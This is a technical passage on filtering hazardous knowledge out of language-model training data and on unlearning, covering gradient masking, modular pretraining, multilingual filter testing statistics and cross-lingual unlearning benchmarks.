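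For recordings, the filter can use the transcripts made for training, with little extra work. For a vision-language model, the developer may have to generate captions just for the filter, then remove each flagged caption and its image. The classifier should check every transcript and caption, with no blocklist screening them first.

Converting media only helps to find documents. Methods for spreading forgetting between formats, such as CrossInf, need examples of their own.

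### Training that tolerates missed documents

Some training methods assume that the filter will miss things. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the model for unwanted knowledge and deletes that part after training. It treats documents in three ways:

| Label | How the document affects training |
|---|---|
| Unwanted | Updates only the reserved part |
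| Harmless | Updates only the rest, with the reserved part switched off |
| None | Updates the whole model normally |

Missed documents fall into the last group. The method relies on the reserved part having already learned to predict similar text, so that most of what the model learns from a missed document is stored there.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. This means about 0.7% of the unlabelled text's training effect (965,000 ÷ 144 million) had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a normal filter would have left all of it. Leakage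 stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a second test, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. This test was more realistic, because articles on medicine or chemistry contain biology that their labels don't mention. The model ended up worse at biology than one trained without any articles labelled as biology, medicine, chemistry or environment, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. Both models needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

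Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They measured how well the models predicted text, because models that small would do badly on WMDP whatever data they were trained on.

Their tests also leave out the error that matters most for an English filter, which is that it might miss nearly every document on a subject in another language, such as Russian. The missed Spanish stories were a random sample of all the Spanish stories, so the reserved part of the model had been trained on plenty of similar text. Whether a part reserved for English biology would absorb Russian biology depends on how much the two share inside the model, and Gaber and colleagues found that small models shared very little between languages. Training on a bilingual corpus with labels only on the English documents would test this directly.

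In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When all the documents were labelled, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering out its subject, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They report that when only some documents were labelled, GRAM removed abilities far better than filtering did.

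A developer can leave a module in place for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This could also reduce the drawbacks of a broad filter, because the version those users receive would still learn from harmless documents flagged by mistake.

These methods apply during pretraining, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts selective gradient masking to existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The method trains designated experts on hazardous text and trains the others on general text with the designated experts switched off. This is meant to make hazardous knowledge fade from the other experts, so that the developer can then remove the designated ones. The shared layers stay frozen throughout, so this training would not remove any hazardous knowledge they hold.

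### The cost of checking

To know whether a filter works in a language, a developer needs relevant documents in that language and a count of how many the filter misses. Suppose it misses none out of *n*. If the true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

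*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

With 300 documents, the limit is 0.99%. Twenty languages in five formats make 100 combinations, so checking each to this standard would take 30,000 relevant documents. Reading and labelling them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

If a check finds a single miss, the developer would need 473 documents for that combination to keep the limit at 1%. Across 100 separate checks, about five combinations would show no misses by luck even if the true miss rate were 1% everywhere. For 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold, each check would need 757 documents with no misses, or 75,700 in total.

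A developer who can accept a miss rate of 10% needs only 29 documents per combination, or 2,900 in total. This may be a sensible first step because it would quickly reveal a filter that fails completely on Russian transcripts.

Pooling the combinations reduces the number of documents needed by less than it appears to. With 15 documents from each of 20 languages, finding all 300 would put the average miss rate at no more than about 1%. But the miss rate for any one language could still be as high as 18%, because only 15 documents test it.

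Finding the relevant documents may take longer than reading them. If one page in 1,000 is relevant, a random search would take about 300,000 pages to find 300, or 30 million pages for all 100 combinations. At 30 seconds a page, that is 250,000 hours. Searching with the filter would be much faster but circular, as it was for O'Brien and colleagues' web pages. Native speakers could search independently using their own vocabulary, which avoids the circularity but may favour well-known sites. A language model could label the pages, but the test would miss any relevant page the model failed to recognise.

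Rare languages may have too few relevant documents to test a filter well. If a corpus contains 100,000 Hausa pages and one in 10,000 is relevant, there are only ten to find. Even if the filter caught all ten, its miss rate on similar future pages could be as high as 26%. Reviewers who read the whole Hausa collection could remove the ten pages by hand and would not need an estimate for that corpus. Otherwise the developer has to test on translated documents, which measures how well the filter recognises translations rather than original Hausa text. A model may also learn little from such a small collection, so the most demanding standard makes more sense for languages with large amounts of text.

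### When wider coverage does harm

A filter with very high recall removes many harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 44% at 98% recall, so it flagged about 125 harmless documents for every 98 relevant ones.

When relevant documents are rarer, a larger share of what a filter removes is harmless. Suppose a filter finds 98% of relevant documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In a collection of 100,000 documents with 1,000 relevant ones, it correctly flags 980 and wrongly flags 1,980. If only 100 are relevant, it correctly flags 98 and wrongly flags 1,998, so about 95% of what it removes is harmless. In a language with little text, those harmless documents could include some of the few pages on medicine or biology.

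Unlearning can also remove too much. Bronec and Helcl argue that a model may infer hazardous information from general biology and chemistry, and that suppressing those fields would make it less useful for legitimate work. In such cases, they prefer to train the model to refuse. Refusal training keeps the general knowledge but also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, and someone who can change the model's weights may recover it.

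There is strong evidence that unlearning harms a model's other languages, but it doesn't show that adding languages to the forget set causes the harm. In Shao and colleagues' tests, each model that lost reading accuracy had unlearned in only one language, with retain examples only in that language. A developer who adds Russian forget examples should probably add Russian retain examples too. Lu and Koehn's two-language mixture left general ability almost unchanged, and Skow and colleagues saw no more damage to other facts with six languages than with one.

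A general test can miss serious local damage. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent lowered reading accuracy only slightly, from 81% to 79%. But the score for facts about neighbouring events, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 0.83 to 0.08 in the language used for unlearning. For a hazardous subject, the developer would need questions on closely related harmless knowledge in every language, which adds to the work of checking.

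That experiment used the part of Shao and colleagues' benchmark, CLLPU, in which forgetting should be limited to one language. For example, a model might have to forget the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics when asked in French, but still describe it in the other nine languages and remember the closing ceremony in all ten. The average score for the target facts in the other languages was 0.81 before unlearning and only 0.18 after unlearning with the best of the six methods.

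Shao and colleagues present this as a stress test of control and don't equate it with deleting knowledge. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would want it gone in every language. Requests limited to one language might come from a publisher with rights to a single translation, or from a legal order in one country. Language is a poor boundary for a legal order. An order in France, for example, would‌ miss people there who ask in English and affect French speakers in other countries. Restricting answers by users' location would fit such an order better than changing the model's weights.
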